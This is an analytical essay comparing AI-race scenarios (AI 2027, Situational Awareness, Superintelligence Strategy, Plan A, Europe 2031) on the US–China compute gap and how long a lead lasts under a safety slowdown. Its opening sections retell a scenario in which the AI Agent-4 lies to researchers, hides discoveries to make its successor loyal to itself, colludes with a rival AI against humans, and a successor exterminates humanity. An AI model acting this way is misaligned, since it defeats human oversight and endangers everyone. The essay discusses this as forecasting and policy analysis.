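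DeepCent is now three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use AI to overthrow the Chinese government, and has seen frightening evidence that AI systems may be disloyal. China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a joint pause, and most Americans favor talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" The president agrees, and the race continues.

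The White House never merges the American companies' chips in this ending, so OpenBrain extends its lead with a compute advantage of only about two to one. The lead stops protecting anyone in early 2028, when China's AI, which is also disloyal, agrees with Agent-5 that they will support each other against humans. Each persuades its government to build up new weapons. In 2029 the two AIs arrange a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both, and in 2030 the successor wipes out humanity.

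### The slowdown ending

Public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 the other way. Before shutting Agent-4 down, OpenBrain locks the shared memory that half a million copies had been using to communicate, so they have to write to one another in English. It also brings in several dozen outside safety researchers, who question isolated copies about their past work and catch them in contradictory lies. Agent-4 turns out to have hidden discoveries that it planned to use to make the next model loyal to itself.

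OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

In November the president carries out the White House's plan to pool American chips. The government closes the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading American rivals and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has 50% of the world's compute. The rivals' leaders cooperate because they get places in the merged project. America has 70% of the world's compute, but the AI Futures Project leaves the other 20 points out of the merged project because those chips are in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to secure.

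| Date | Lead in the race ending | Lead in the slowdown ending | Compute advantage in the slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | 2 months | 2 months | 2 to 1 |
| November 2027 | 3 months | Shrinking | 5 to 1 after the merger |
| December 2027 | Not stated | None | 5 to 1 |
| February 2028 | Not stated | Slight | 5 to 1 |

By December OpenBrain has used up its lead, and the two sides' AIs are about equally capable. In January OpenBrain has Safer-2, which is loyal and transparent but only about as capable as Agent-4 was in October, so the safety work has set OpenBrain back about three months. In February its successor, Safer-3, has a progress multiplier of 200, while DeepCent's model has 150. The AI Futures Project attributes the new lead to OpenBrain's extra compute. American cyberattacks also contribute, slowing DeepCent by 25% in December and 40% in February.

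In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain regains its lead partly because DeepCent advances more slowly than in the race ending. Dean's security forecast, which follows the race ending, gives DeepCent a multiplier of 200 in December 2027. At that pace, DeepCent would have reached 200 two months before OpenBrain did in the slowdown ending. Dean's forecast already has cyberattacks slowing DeepCent by 40% in December, so they don't explain the difference. The slowdown ending may therefore understate how hard it is to win back a lead.

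### How long a lead lasts

A simple, purely illustrative model shows how long a leader can slow down before its rival catches up. Suppose the leader makes algorithmic progress at 25 times the normal human rate and the follower at 10 times, as in August 2027. If the follower would need two months at its present pace to reach the leader's current position, it is 2 × 10 = 20 months of normal progress behind.

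If the leader slows to a fraction f of its full speed, the gap shrinks by 10 − 25f months of normal progress every month. The lead therefore lasts 20 ÷ (10 − 25f) months. For any lead L and any ratio R between the two full speeds, the formula is:

T = L ÷ (1 − fR)

If the leader stops completely, it loses its lead in two months. If it slows to 20% of full speed, it loses the lead in four. At 40% it never loses the lead, because its speed falls from 25 to 10, the same as the other side's.

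| Lead | Speed ratio | Lead lasts, full stop | Lead lasts, 20% speed | Lead lasts, 40% speed | Slowest speed that keeps the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 2 months | 2.9 months | 5 months | 67% |
| 2 months | 2.5 | 2 months | 4 months | Forever | 40% |
| 2 months | 4 | 2 months | 10 months | Forever | 25% |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 6 months | 8.6 months | 15 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 6 months | 12 months | Forever | 40% |
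| 8 months | 1.4 | 8 months | 11 months | 18 months | 71% |

The length of the lead determines how long the leader can stop completely, while its speed relative to its rival determines how much it can slow down indefinitely. Theft mainly affects the length of the lead, and compute mainly affects relative speed. A country that has far more chips but whose model has been stolen can't pause for long, but it can still put a large part of its effort into safety.

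The last row is a rough guess at the position in late 2026. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a policy research group, estimates that the United States has about ten times China's compute and is about eight months ahead. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a developer with a tenth of its rival's compute progresses about 70% as fast overall, which makes the speed ratio 1.4. On these numbers, an American leader could stop for much longer than OpenBrain could, but it would lose ground if it slowed by more than 29%.

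Merging American chips improves the ratio. By the same estimates, giving OpenBrain 2.5 times as much compute would make its research about 1.9 times as fast, raising its full speed in the example from 25 to 48. It could then keep its lead while working at 21% of full speed. In the story, the merger comes a month after the vote, when OpenBrain has already lost much of its lead. An earlier merger might have let it spend nearly four fifths of its research effort on safety without falling behind.

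Sabotage has a similar effect. If cyberattacks slow DeepCent by 25%, from 10 to 7.5, OpenBrain can keep its lead while running at 30% of full speed instead of 40%.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The model overestimates how long the lead lasts in the slowdown ending. Safer-1 works at 29% of Agent-4's speed (20 ÷ 70), so the model predicts a two-month lead will last seven months, but OpenBrain loses it in about two.

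The main reason is that OpenBrain gives up its best model as well as some of its speed. Its multiplier had already passed 20 between June and August, so switching to Safer-1 at the end of October sets it back about three months, which is longer than its entire lead. A developer that can keep using its best model while making it safe has far more time than one that has to replace it.

The model also holds the follower's speed constant. OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 between June and August. If DeepCent's rose just as quickly while OpenBrain stayed at a fixed fraction of its August speed, a full stop would use up the lead in 1.4 months instead of two. A cut to 20% would use it up in 1.9 months, and a cut to 40% in 2.4 months instead of never.

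A new theft could remove the lead overnight. A pause makes theft more attractive because the target model stays the best available while spies copy it. IFP thinks American companies cannot currently prevent the theft of their models' weights, and warns that China could use a stolen model to automate its own research.

But slowing the leader can also slow the follower. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distill and worse algorithms to steal. If half of DeepCent's progress came from copying OpenBrain, a full stop by OpenBrain would eventually halve DeepCent's speed, so a two-month lead could last up to four months.

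All of these calculations require knowing the size of the lead. The committee accepts two months as fact, but real estimates of China's lag in 2026 ranged from two to ten months, depending on the tests. The scenario's own figures are also inconsistent. DeepCent is three months behind in November in the race ending, but the multipliers in Dean's supplement imply a lag of less than two months in December. A three-month stop with a lead of 1.7 months would put the leader more than a month behind.

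### Would a longer lead have changed the vote?

Both endings start with the same evidence and the same two-month lead, so the lead can't explain why the votes differ. Two members change sides, and the AI Futures Project says public pressure and fear of misalignment led to the decision to slow down.

In the race ending, OpenBrain's supporters first argue that the lead is too short to give up. A month later the lead is longer, and they treat that as a reason not to stop either. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain is slightly ahead in February 2028, and Safer-3 describes three options: hold back and let China overtake, race hard, or make a deal. Here too, the president chooses to race. In April some people beg for more time to check whether the first superintelligent model, Safer-4, is loyal, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind.

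China, by contrast, is interested in an agreement whenever it is behind or expects to fall behind. It approaches American diplomats in August 2027, offers concessions in November in the race ending, and wants a mutual slowdown in December in the slowdown ending. But it doesn't slow down alone. DeepCent keeps going even though it suspects its model is disloyal, because stopping would put it further behind. In *AI 2027*, the country that is ahead can slow down without falling behind, but its lead also makes bargaining seem unnecessary.

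A much longer lead might still have changed the October vote, which split only 6–4. If DeepCent had been a year behind, the executives would have lost their best argument and had to rely on the evidence being inconclusive. IFP similarly argues that, in real policy, a larger American lead would make it easier for the government and companies to justify spending more compute on safety. But that does not guarantee they would choose to do so, and OpenBrain's leaders want to keep racing even as their lead grows.

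The endings are weak evidence on this question, because they record what the AI Futures Project thought would happen. The group wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. It then went back to the same vote and wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for humans to stay in control. It prefers slowing down but does not recommend many of the other choices in that ending. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the group's later proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

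### Safety rules that cost almost nothing

Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, considers the safety measures that legislators were actually debating, which are much less burdensome than slowing down. These included California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would make large AI companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties.

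Alexander estimates the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test AI models, at $5 million and $15 million. A large company might pay $25 million for the same work. Training GPT-6 was likely to cost $25–75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to that cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would matter more, and suggested a total of about 1% of training costs. A later round of rules, such as outside audits and chips that report their location, might add another 1%.

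If the United States has ten times as much compute as China, a 2% increase in costs means it can still train a model about 9.8 times as large as China's best (10 ÷ 1.02). Alexander equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, the 2% increase shortens that lead by three to six days. Using IFP's lead of eight months, the reduction is about two days.

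The estimate could be far too low. Alexander considers the possibility that there are ten measures and each adds 10% to the cost of training. Training would then cost 2 to 2.6 times as much, depending on whether the increases add or multiply, which would leave an advantage of four to five times. That would be a serious loss, and the same increase would wipe out the advantage of a project like OpenBrain, which has only twice its rival's compute.

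Alexander argues that export policy matters far more to the race than a 1% safety cost. In an IFP projection, the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, but only ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling advanced chips to China could cut the ratio to about two. This is a good reply to people who oppose safety rules but support exports, as Alexander says some officials do. It doesn't show that expensive safety rules would be harmless.

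Another objection is that some safety advocates want more than cheap tests and would stop AI development altogether. Alexander replies that most of them want a pause that would also bind China. He also expects China to compete mainly by using AI in factories, drones and public services, where it can manage with somewhat worse models. Rules such as Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination could slow American adoption in these areas, but they don't address catastrophic risk.

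Some safety measures might even lengthen the lead. Stronger security would protect models from spies, and chips that report their location would be harder to smuggle. Alexander also argues that modest rules could prevent an accident that would lead the public to demand much harsher rules.

The calculation works well for measures whose cost is mostly money. It works less well for delay, which extra chips can't always offset. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week in September 2027, so a two-week safety test before each new model could mean losing two years of normal progress, even if the test itself were cheap. The calculation doesn't contradict *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped write, because the committee in that scenario is deciding whether to give up most or all of its speed, far more than 2%.

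### Anthropic's six-week delay

A real company, Anthropic, made a small version of this choice in November 2026, when it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for slower AI development in September (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He announced the delay, along with other new steps, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The delay was meant to improve the security of Anthropic's weights and the alignment of its models, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it.

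Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than 6–12 months. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, but it could be half or more of Anthropic's lead over an American rival. A company that slows down alone in 2026 therefore has more reason to worry about American rivals than Chinese ones. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's American competitors are about six months behind in July 2027, while China's DeepCent, with its stolen model, is much closer.

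The delay probably sets progress back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Three days would be less than 2% of a six-month lead.

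Some readers doubt that the pause is a sacrifice. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter asks whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Others reply that employees would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety. One of them suspects that American companies feel freer to slow down because they have made distillation harder and Chinese companies are falling behind. If so, a longer lead helped produce some caution, but the commenter is guessing at the companies' motives.

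Amodei also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested these waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model, as Lifland did:

| Measure | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
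|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | about 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days |

(The first two columns are Lifland's medians and the last is Gould and Bostock's result.)

These waits have a larger effect than the six-week delay because they apply to each new model throughout the period of rapid progress. Research can continue during a wait because a company can keep using its previous model, which is only slightly worse. If Chinese progress continued unchanged, a 126-day delay would use up between a third and two thirds of a 6–12 month lead.

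Amodei's answer to worries about China resembles Alexander's. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports and agrees with Amodei's view that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei rejects a complete stop, partly because it might let an authoritarian state build powerful AI first.

Amodei and Lifland disagree mostly about how much time safety needs. In an earlier essay, Amodei hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". That is longer than the lead Amodei thinks American companies usually have, so they could gain all of it only if China slowed down too. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible while seeking an agreement with China. If China refused, Lifland would have American companies continue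 as slowly as they could without losing.

IFP estimates that raising the American compute advantage from tenfold to more than a hundredfold would add only several months to the lead. Stopping distillation might add another seven months. In the best case, these policies together might extend the lead to a little over two years.

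## How other scenarios set the gap and what they conclude from it

OpenBrain's two-month lead in *AI 2027* is too short for a long pause. Former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner had warned of such a situation in *Situational Awareness*, his June 2024 essay series about the race to superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost everything. Other writers have since proposed widening the American lead or trading it away, or have predicted that rivals would sabotage it. They all think the United States has far more AI chips than China, so they mostly disagree about other things.

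### A lead to spend on safety

In "The Free World Must Prevail", the chapter of *Situational Awareness* on China, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead gives a country time to make its AI systems safe. Once AI automates AI research, the leader may need to stop for perhaps six months to do this, or give a large part of its compute to safety research. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after a six-month stop, but one with a two-month lead would be four months behind, so Aschenbrenner expects it to race on without stopping.

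Aschenbrenner doesn't estimate either country's share of compute, but argues that export controls alone won't keep China out of the race. By 2024 the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make 7-nanometer chips. Aschenbrenner thinks these are good enough, because Nvidia used 7-nanometer manufacturing for the A100, the H100's predecessor. Huawei's 910B performed about as well as an A100 and cost about $17,000. An H100 had about three times the performance and cost $20,000–25,000, so a dollar spent on H100s bought 2 to 2.6 times as much compute.

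The extra cost of a whole Chinese data center would be smaller. Making a chip, including its memory and packaging, costs less than 20% of the price Nvidia charges, and chips account for 50–60% of the cost of a data center. Manufacturing is therefore at most 12% of the total. If manufacturing cost China three times as much, the data center would cost up to 24% more. Aschenbrenner thinks China could afford even a tenfold increase, though by the same arithmetic that could double the cost of the data center.

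Aschenbrenner expects electricity to limit the largest data centers more than chips do. A trillion-dollar cluster would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner's argument about power has held up better than his argument about chips, though he did call the number of chips SMIC could make a critical open question. He was also surprised that the United States wasn't restricting high-bandwidth memory. It began restricting it six months later, and memory became Huawei's main constraint. China could probably pay for very large clusters and power them, but it can't yet make enough chips to fill them.

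Aschenbrenner worries more about algorithms, which he estimates account for at least half of AI progress. He thinks the American advantage in algorithms could soon be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. That would equal or far exceed any recent estimate of the chip gap. A spy could explain the main ideas in an hour-long call. Some people reply that a thief would also need unwritten practical know-how, but Aschenbrenner answers that Chinese developers already know how to run large training runs and would only need the recipe. If they also stole the weights of an automated AI researcher, they could start their own intelligence explosion and might finish first by taking fewer precautions.

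Aschenbrenner considers an early safety treaty "fanciful" because a few months of secret AI progress might be decisive, which would give both sides a strong reason to cheat. Cold War agreements left each side with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a country gained little by secretly building a few more. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only when the United States was clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept limits on dangerous AI.

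Very little of this argument depends on chip counts. The case for better security follows from how easily algorithms spread. The case for racing depends on the assumptions that China will make an all-out effort once it takes AGI seriously, and that it will accept American terms once it sees that it has lost. Chan (2026) disputed the first assumption in testimony to a House committee, saying that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. The argument also depends on the race having a definite end, and Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, observes that the forecasts all converge on a single decisive event.

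### Widening the lead by 2028

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, describes a continuing contest between democracies and authoritarian governments and rejects the idea of a finish line. Anthropic still considers the next two years critical because it expects AI to transform economies and militaries by 2028.

Anthropic's paper has the largest compute gap of these works. It cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions, and a projection that Huawei will fall further behind Nvidia in 2027. Yet it puts the American lead in models at only "several months". It attributes the narrow lead partly to China's talented researchers and otherwise to smuggled chips, chips in foreign data centers, and distillation.

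In the first of its two scenarios, the US government closes these routes. American models are 12–24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match that year's new models until 2029 or 2030. In the other scenario, the government leaves the routes open or relaxes its controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China then uses its slightly weaker models more widely in its economy and armed forces, and sells cheap AI services abroad. Huawei and Alibaba can build data centers in other countries because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented, meet much of the demand in China.

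A lead in Anthropic's range of 12–24 months would require more than a large chip advantage. IFP estimates that an 11-fold advantage would give a lead of about 15 months if distillation stopped, but less than a year if it continued.

The part about Chinese data centers abroad fits less well with the chip figures. If China exported every chip Huawei makes in 2026, those chips would make up less than 2% of the world's compute at the end of the year. That might be enough to win many customers in poorer countries, but China would have trouble supplying a large part of the world.

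Some critics say a shortage of chips will make Chinese developers more inventive. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because developers have to run experiments. An advantage in chips therefore becomes an advantage in algorithms, and AI that does its own research should strengthen the effect.

The May paper attributes most past gains in capability to using more compute, but Kaplan, Anthropic's own chief science officer, has since credited better algorithms for most of the recent gains. Both can be right if developers need chips mainly for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Much would then depend on whether China could learn the results without running the experiments, and chip controls can't prevent that.

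The US government has already acted on one of Anthropic's recommendations. In January the House had voted 369–22 to restrict China's use of American chips in foreign data centers, but the Senate had not passed the bill by May. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule partly overlaps with that bill.

The two scenarios differ mainly in what the American government does, while China's government reacts very little. Anthropic expects a commanding American lead to deter aggression and give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices. It thinks a close race would lead companies to test models less before release and make governments reluctant to regulate. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, American leaders lose interest in bargaining as their lead grows. The earlier paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes pursuing a lead at all and favors cooperation and deterrence.

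### A lead that rivals would sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect deterrence, but they think it would work against whoever was about to win. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data. They argue that no great power would let a rival finish a project that could bring permanent dominance, because success would leave other powers at the rival's mercy and failure might release an AI that nobody could control.

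They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A worried government would begin with spying. It could then secretly sabotage training, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the victim might not notice. If that didn't work, the government could launch open cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply. It could then strike the data center with missiles, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. The three authors think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

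The leader could try to hide its data centers underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get in, and the rival could attack during construction.

The argument Hendrycks and colleagues make barely depends on the size of the compute gap. They say the West has a "decisive AI chip advantage" but never estimate it. A country doesn't need many chips to damage a data center, so doubling the American lead would give the United States no extra protection. Pooling chips, as the White House does in *AI 2027*, might make the United States more vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a single American project in the desert would be visible to satellites and easy to attack. It would also need many Chinese researchers, which would make secrets harder to keep.

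They apply the same objection to Aschenbrenner's plan for a decisive American victory, writing that China would not wait for the United States to finish and then accept its terms. Aschenbrenner had partly foreseen this. He expected strong incentives to attack an enemy's clusters before they produced an unbeatable weapon, and wanted to offer those terms partly to prevent a last-minute attack. The disagreement is about whether China would believe the offer in time.

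Hendrycks and colleagues also want less security than Aschenbrenner. He would secure American companies against Chinese intelligence, while they recommend protecting models from well-financed terrorist groups. They argue that some spying makes deterrence more stable, because a government that can see a rival's project is less likely to attack out of ignorance. They also want governments to allow inspections, agree on which projects are threatening, and build data centers far from cities.

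Chip numbers matter more in the other parts of their strategy. They expect a country's economic power to depend on how many AI workers its chips can run, and they want to track every advanced chip so that terrorists and small hostile states can't get them. They also warn that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the West's supply of new chips while China continued to make its own, reversing the West's advantage. They note that many analysts put the chance of an invasion within a decade at 10% or more.

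An invasion now would probably not reverse the gap quickly. If 72% of the 52 million H100e sold by the end of 2026 are in the United States, it would have about 37 million, compared with 3.4 million inside China. If American supply then stopped, all existing chips kept working, and Huawei doubled its 2026 output every year, China would need more than four years to catch up. Huawei would also have to replace the foreign memory it relies on. The danger of a quick reversal was greater in early 2025, when the United States had far fewer chips, and it would become serious again if AI progress took until the 2030s.

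The main published objection is the risk of military escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising, but doubts that it could permanently halt AI progress rather than slow it. In *AI 2027*, for example, American cyberattacks never slow DeepCent by more than 40%. If developers learned to protect their projects against cyberattacks and other sabotage, the paper argues, governments could threaten each other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

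Hendrycks and colleagues already accept some of this. They describe MAIM as a stalemate that postpones superintelligence, and don't want it to last for decades. They argue that governments should use the time to develop ways of checking each other's projects, and then build superintelligence slowly under joint supervision. But the stalemate works only if each government can detect a dangerous project, is willing to attack it, and can convince the other side of both, and none of these conditions follows from the chip gap.

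### Trading the lead for a deal

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a negotiated slowdown. The group wrote *AI 2027* as a prediction but presents this scenario, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence in 2030 without a deal, and the deal delays it until 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that 2030 is later than he expects, but it is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project.

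The group starts from a wider compute gap than the fivefold one it described in 2025. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the regional shares:

- Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute, China 8% and everyone else 12%.
- In 2040, the United States has 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%.

The American advantage over China therefore falls from 10:1 to less than 2:1. The United States keeps its chips but gives up more than half of its share of world compute. Because world compute grows about 10,000-fold during the 2030s, US compute still grows more than 4,000-fold, while China's grows about 25,000-fold.

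This makes the offer attractive to China. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains that Chinese leaders share American fears about losing control of AI and are losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for them. The American president fears an uncontrolled intelligence explosion but believes that slowing down alone would let China overtake the US. The AI Futures Project tries to have China act in its own interest throughout, but assumes that America makes wise decisions.

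The two governments don't have to trust each other. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because so few companies design or make them. They then use sales records and the visible power use of large data centers to find 98.5% of existing chips, and move these to sites that each side can inspect. Companies must publish their training methods, so many developers in different countries can reach similar capabilities and stealing a rival's algorithms becomes largely pointless.

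The remaining 1.5% could support a secret project. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan estimates that such a project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal. The AI Futures Project assumes that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would need about 11 years to do what a leading company could do in one. This fits Alexander's report that a secret project would take more than a decade to become dangerous, and helps explain why the plan ends in 2040. The result depends heavily on how much compute is assumed to speed up progress. If algorithms leaked to the secret project, or it found a way to do useful research with few chips, it would become dangerous sooner.

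#### Would China carry out its threat?

Each side can also destroy the other's new chips. The United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips stop working unless they keep receiving encrypted messages from the rival government. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, lists this reversibility as one of the plan's four principles.

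Forethought, a research group, doubts that China's threat to retaliate would deter the United States from cheating. Under the deal, each country keeps some older chips in storage, in proportion to its share before the deal. If the United States cheated and China retaliated, both would lose their new data centers and have only the stored chips. The American advantage, less than 2 to 1 under the deal, would return to 10 to 1. By retaliating, China would destroy much of its own economy and worsen its position in the race, so an American president might reasonably expect it not to.

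A breakdown would also be more dangerous than the original race, because the world would have many more chips, which Forethought compares to accumulating dry tinder. Compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Inspectors might not notice it until it was over.

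Forethought leans toward freezing the number of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if the freeze proved unnecessary, but would find it very hard to scrap existing data centers. Two disadvantages are that developers might have to use more efficient models whose reasoning people can't read, and that better algorithms could leak to secret projects. Despite these criticisms, Forethought is sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it reduces the risk of an AI takeover much more than it raises the risk of Chinese domination.

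The AI Futures Project said a similar proposal, to dismantle the chip industry altogether, was plausibly as good as Plan A or better. But it worried that a secret project with 100,000 processors, which has little strategic value in a world full of data centers, could be decisive in a world without them. The person who proposed dismantling the industry replied that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip factories probably wouldn't start such a project, and would bomb anyone else's.

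#### Objections about politics

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that inspection can't give either government a reason to keep the agreement as leaders and the balance of power change. The plan also needs more trust than its supporters suggest, because each side has to believe the other's initial declarations and accept that inspectors won't also spy. The plan's assessment acknowledges that much of the necessary monitoring equipment doesn't exist yet.

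*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement settles too little. The two countries agree to show each other what they are doing, but then use threats and bargaining to decide which training methods to ban. On this view, the deal gives governments better information for using force against each other without removing their reasons to do so.

These objections point to a real difficulty in the bargain, because the more equal the final shares are, the more China gains by joining and the more the United States gives up. A tenfold gap gives Washington a stronger bargaining position, but it doesn't determine whether Washington will use it to make a deal or to try to win the race. Aschenbrenner would offer China terms once victory was certain, and Anthropic also expects talks to go best with a large American lead, whereas Plan A would have the United States accept something close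 to a tie.

Kokotajlo has since moved toward putting domestic rules before a deal with China. He told Lawfare that he partly regrets having almost nothing important happen in the scenario before the deal. Serious domestic rules might be easier to pass and could make China more willing to follow. He was also encouraged by a petition in which 1,000 employees of AI companies asked that the government have the power to slow AI development.

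Many readers reject the plan's premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that this was the loudest objection, and that these critics therefore saw no reason to slow down. Forecasts have shifted toward earlier dates since July, but the timing remains uncertain. If the critics are right, the United States would give up much of its advantage to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

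### Moving the forecast to Europe

*Europe 2031* applies the same compute forecasts to a different question, how much influence Europe will have if it owns few chips. The AI Futures Project predicted in 2025 that the world's AI compute would use 435 gigawatts by 2030. *Europe 2031* lowers this to about 370 gigawatts by 2031, in line with the group's later work. It forecasts that annual growth will slow from 2.2 times to 1.25 times, mainly because of a shortage of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines.

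As a check, it estimates that the world will have about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce enough for 390–430 gigawatts from 2026 onward, slightly more than the forecast requires.

China's share of the world's AI power starts at about 11%, based on Epoch AI's data on who owns chips, and grows to 15% by 2031, following the AI Futures Project. Europe's share is based on a list of existing and planned data centers, which have about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 and 21 in 2031. The rest of the world gets about 11%, and the United States a little under 70%.

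An epilogue describes a scenario in which Europe adopts a much more ambitious policy and reaches 15% of the world's compute. The world total stays the same because chipmakers are already producing nearly as much as they can. About 9 percentage points of Europe's gain come from the United States and 1.5 from China, which loses less because it is already replacing Western chips with its own.

| Share of world AI power in 2031 | Present policies | Epilogue |
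|---|---|---|
| United States | about 69% | about 60% |
| China | about 15% | about 13.5% |
| Europe | just over 5% | 15% |
| Ratio of United States to China | 4.6 | 4.4 |

In the epilogue, Europe triples its share, but the gap between the United States and China hardly changes.

The 4.6-fold gap also looks much smaller than the tenfold gap in Plan A, although both works draw on the AI Futures Project's research. The unit could account for most of the difference, because China's less efficient chips make its present share more than twice as large in power as in H100e. If that ratio held until 2031, China's 15% of power would be about 7% of performance, close to the 8% in Plan A, and the American advantage would be about 11 to 1. Comparing the 15% in *Europe 2031* directly with the 15% in the AI Futures Project's 2025 work would hide a rough doubling of the estimated gap.

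The forecast's political conclusion assumes that other governments will hesitate to cut off a region with a meaningful share of the world's compute. That depends on who controls the chips. Part of Europe's gain in the epilogue would come from American companies building there, and the US government might still be able to tell those companies whom to serve. *Europe 2031* acknowledges that some announced data centers may never open and that others are missing from its list, but it expects these errors to partly cancel out.

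### Same gap, different advice

Measured in the same units, the gap is about 10 or 11 to 1 in Anthropic's scenario, the AI Futures Project's Plan A and *Europe 2031*. Anthropic wants to protect the American advantage, Plan A would trade most of it for a slowdown, and *Europe 2031* would move part of it to Europe. Because all three start from about the same gap, the choice between their recommendations depends on whether a far stronger United States would use its lead responsibly, and whether China would wait, bargain or attack.

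A different estimate of the compute gap would still change some of the conclusions. If China had half as much compute as the United States, the 12–24 month lead in Anthropic's scenario would be hard to believe even without distillation, and China would gain much less from an enforced tie. Aschenbrenner's argument about theft and the MAIM argument would hold almost unchanged.

| | Situational Awareness | Anthropic | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI Futures Project, Plan A | *Europe 2031* |
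|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute gap, US to China | No figure | 11 to 1 if controls tighten | "Decisive" Western advantage, no figure | 10 to 1 before the deal, under 2 to 1 in 2040 | 4.6 to 1 in power in 2031 |
| Chinese chip supply | Older chips are good enough, and China may make many | Huawei makes 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2027; smuggling and rental add more | Heavy state investment; China gains if war cuts off Taiwan | Both countries control new supply | China reaches 15% of world power |
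| Centralization | Democratic allies lead together | Several American companies lead | One big project would invite attack | Many companies work under joint inspection | Compute spreads to more regions |
| Theft and copying | Could erase the American lead | Distillation keeps China close | Spying helps to stabilize deterrence | Companies publish their methods | Not part of the compute forecast |
| Size of lead | Two years is safe, two months is not | 12–24 months, or a few months | Rivals won't tolerate a large one | Governments shrink it on purpose | No estimate |
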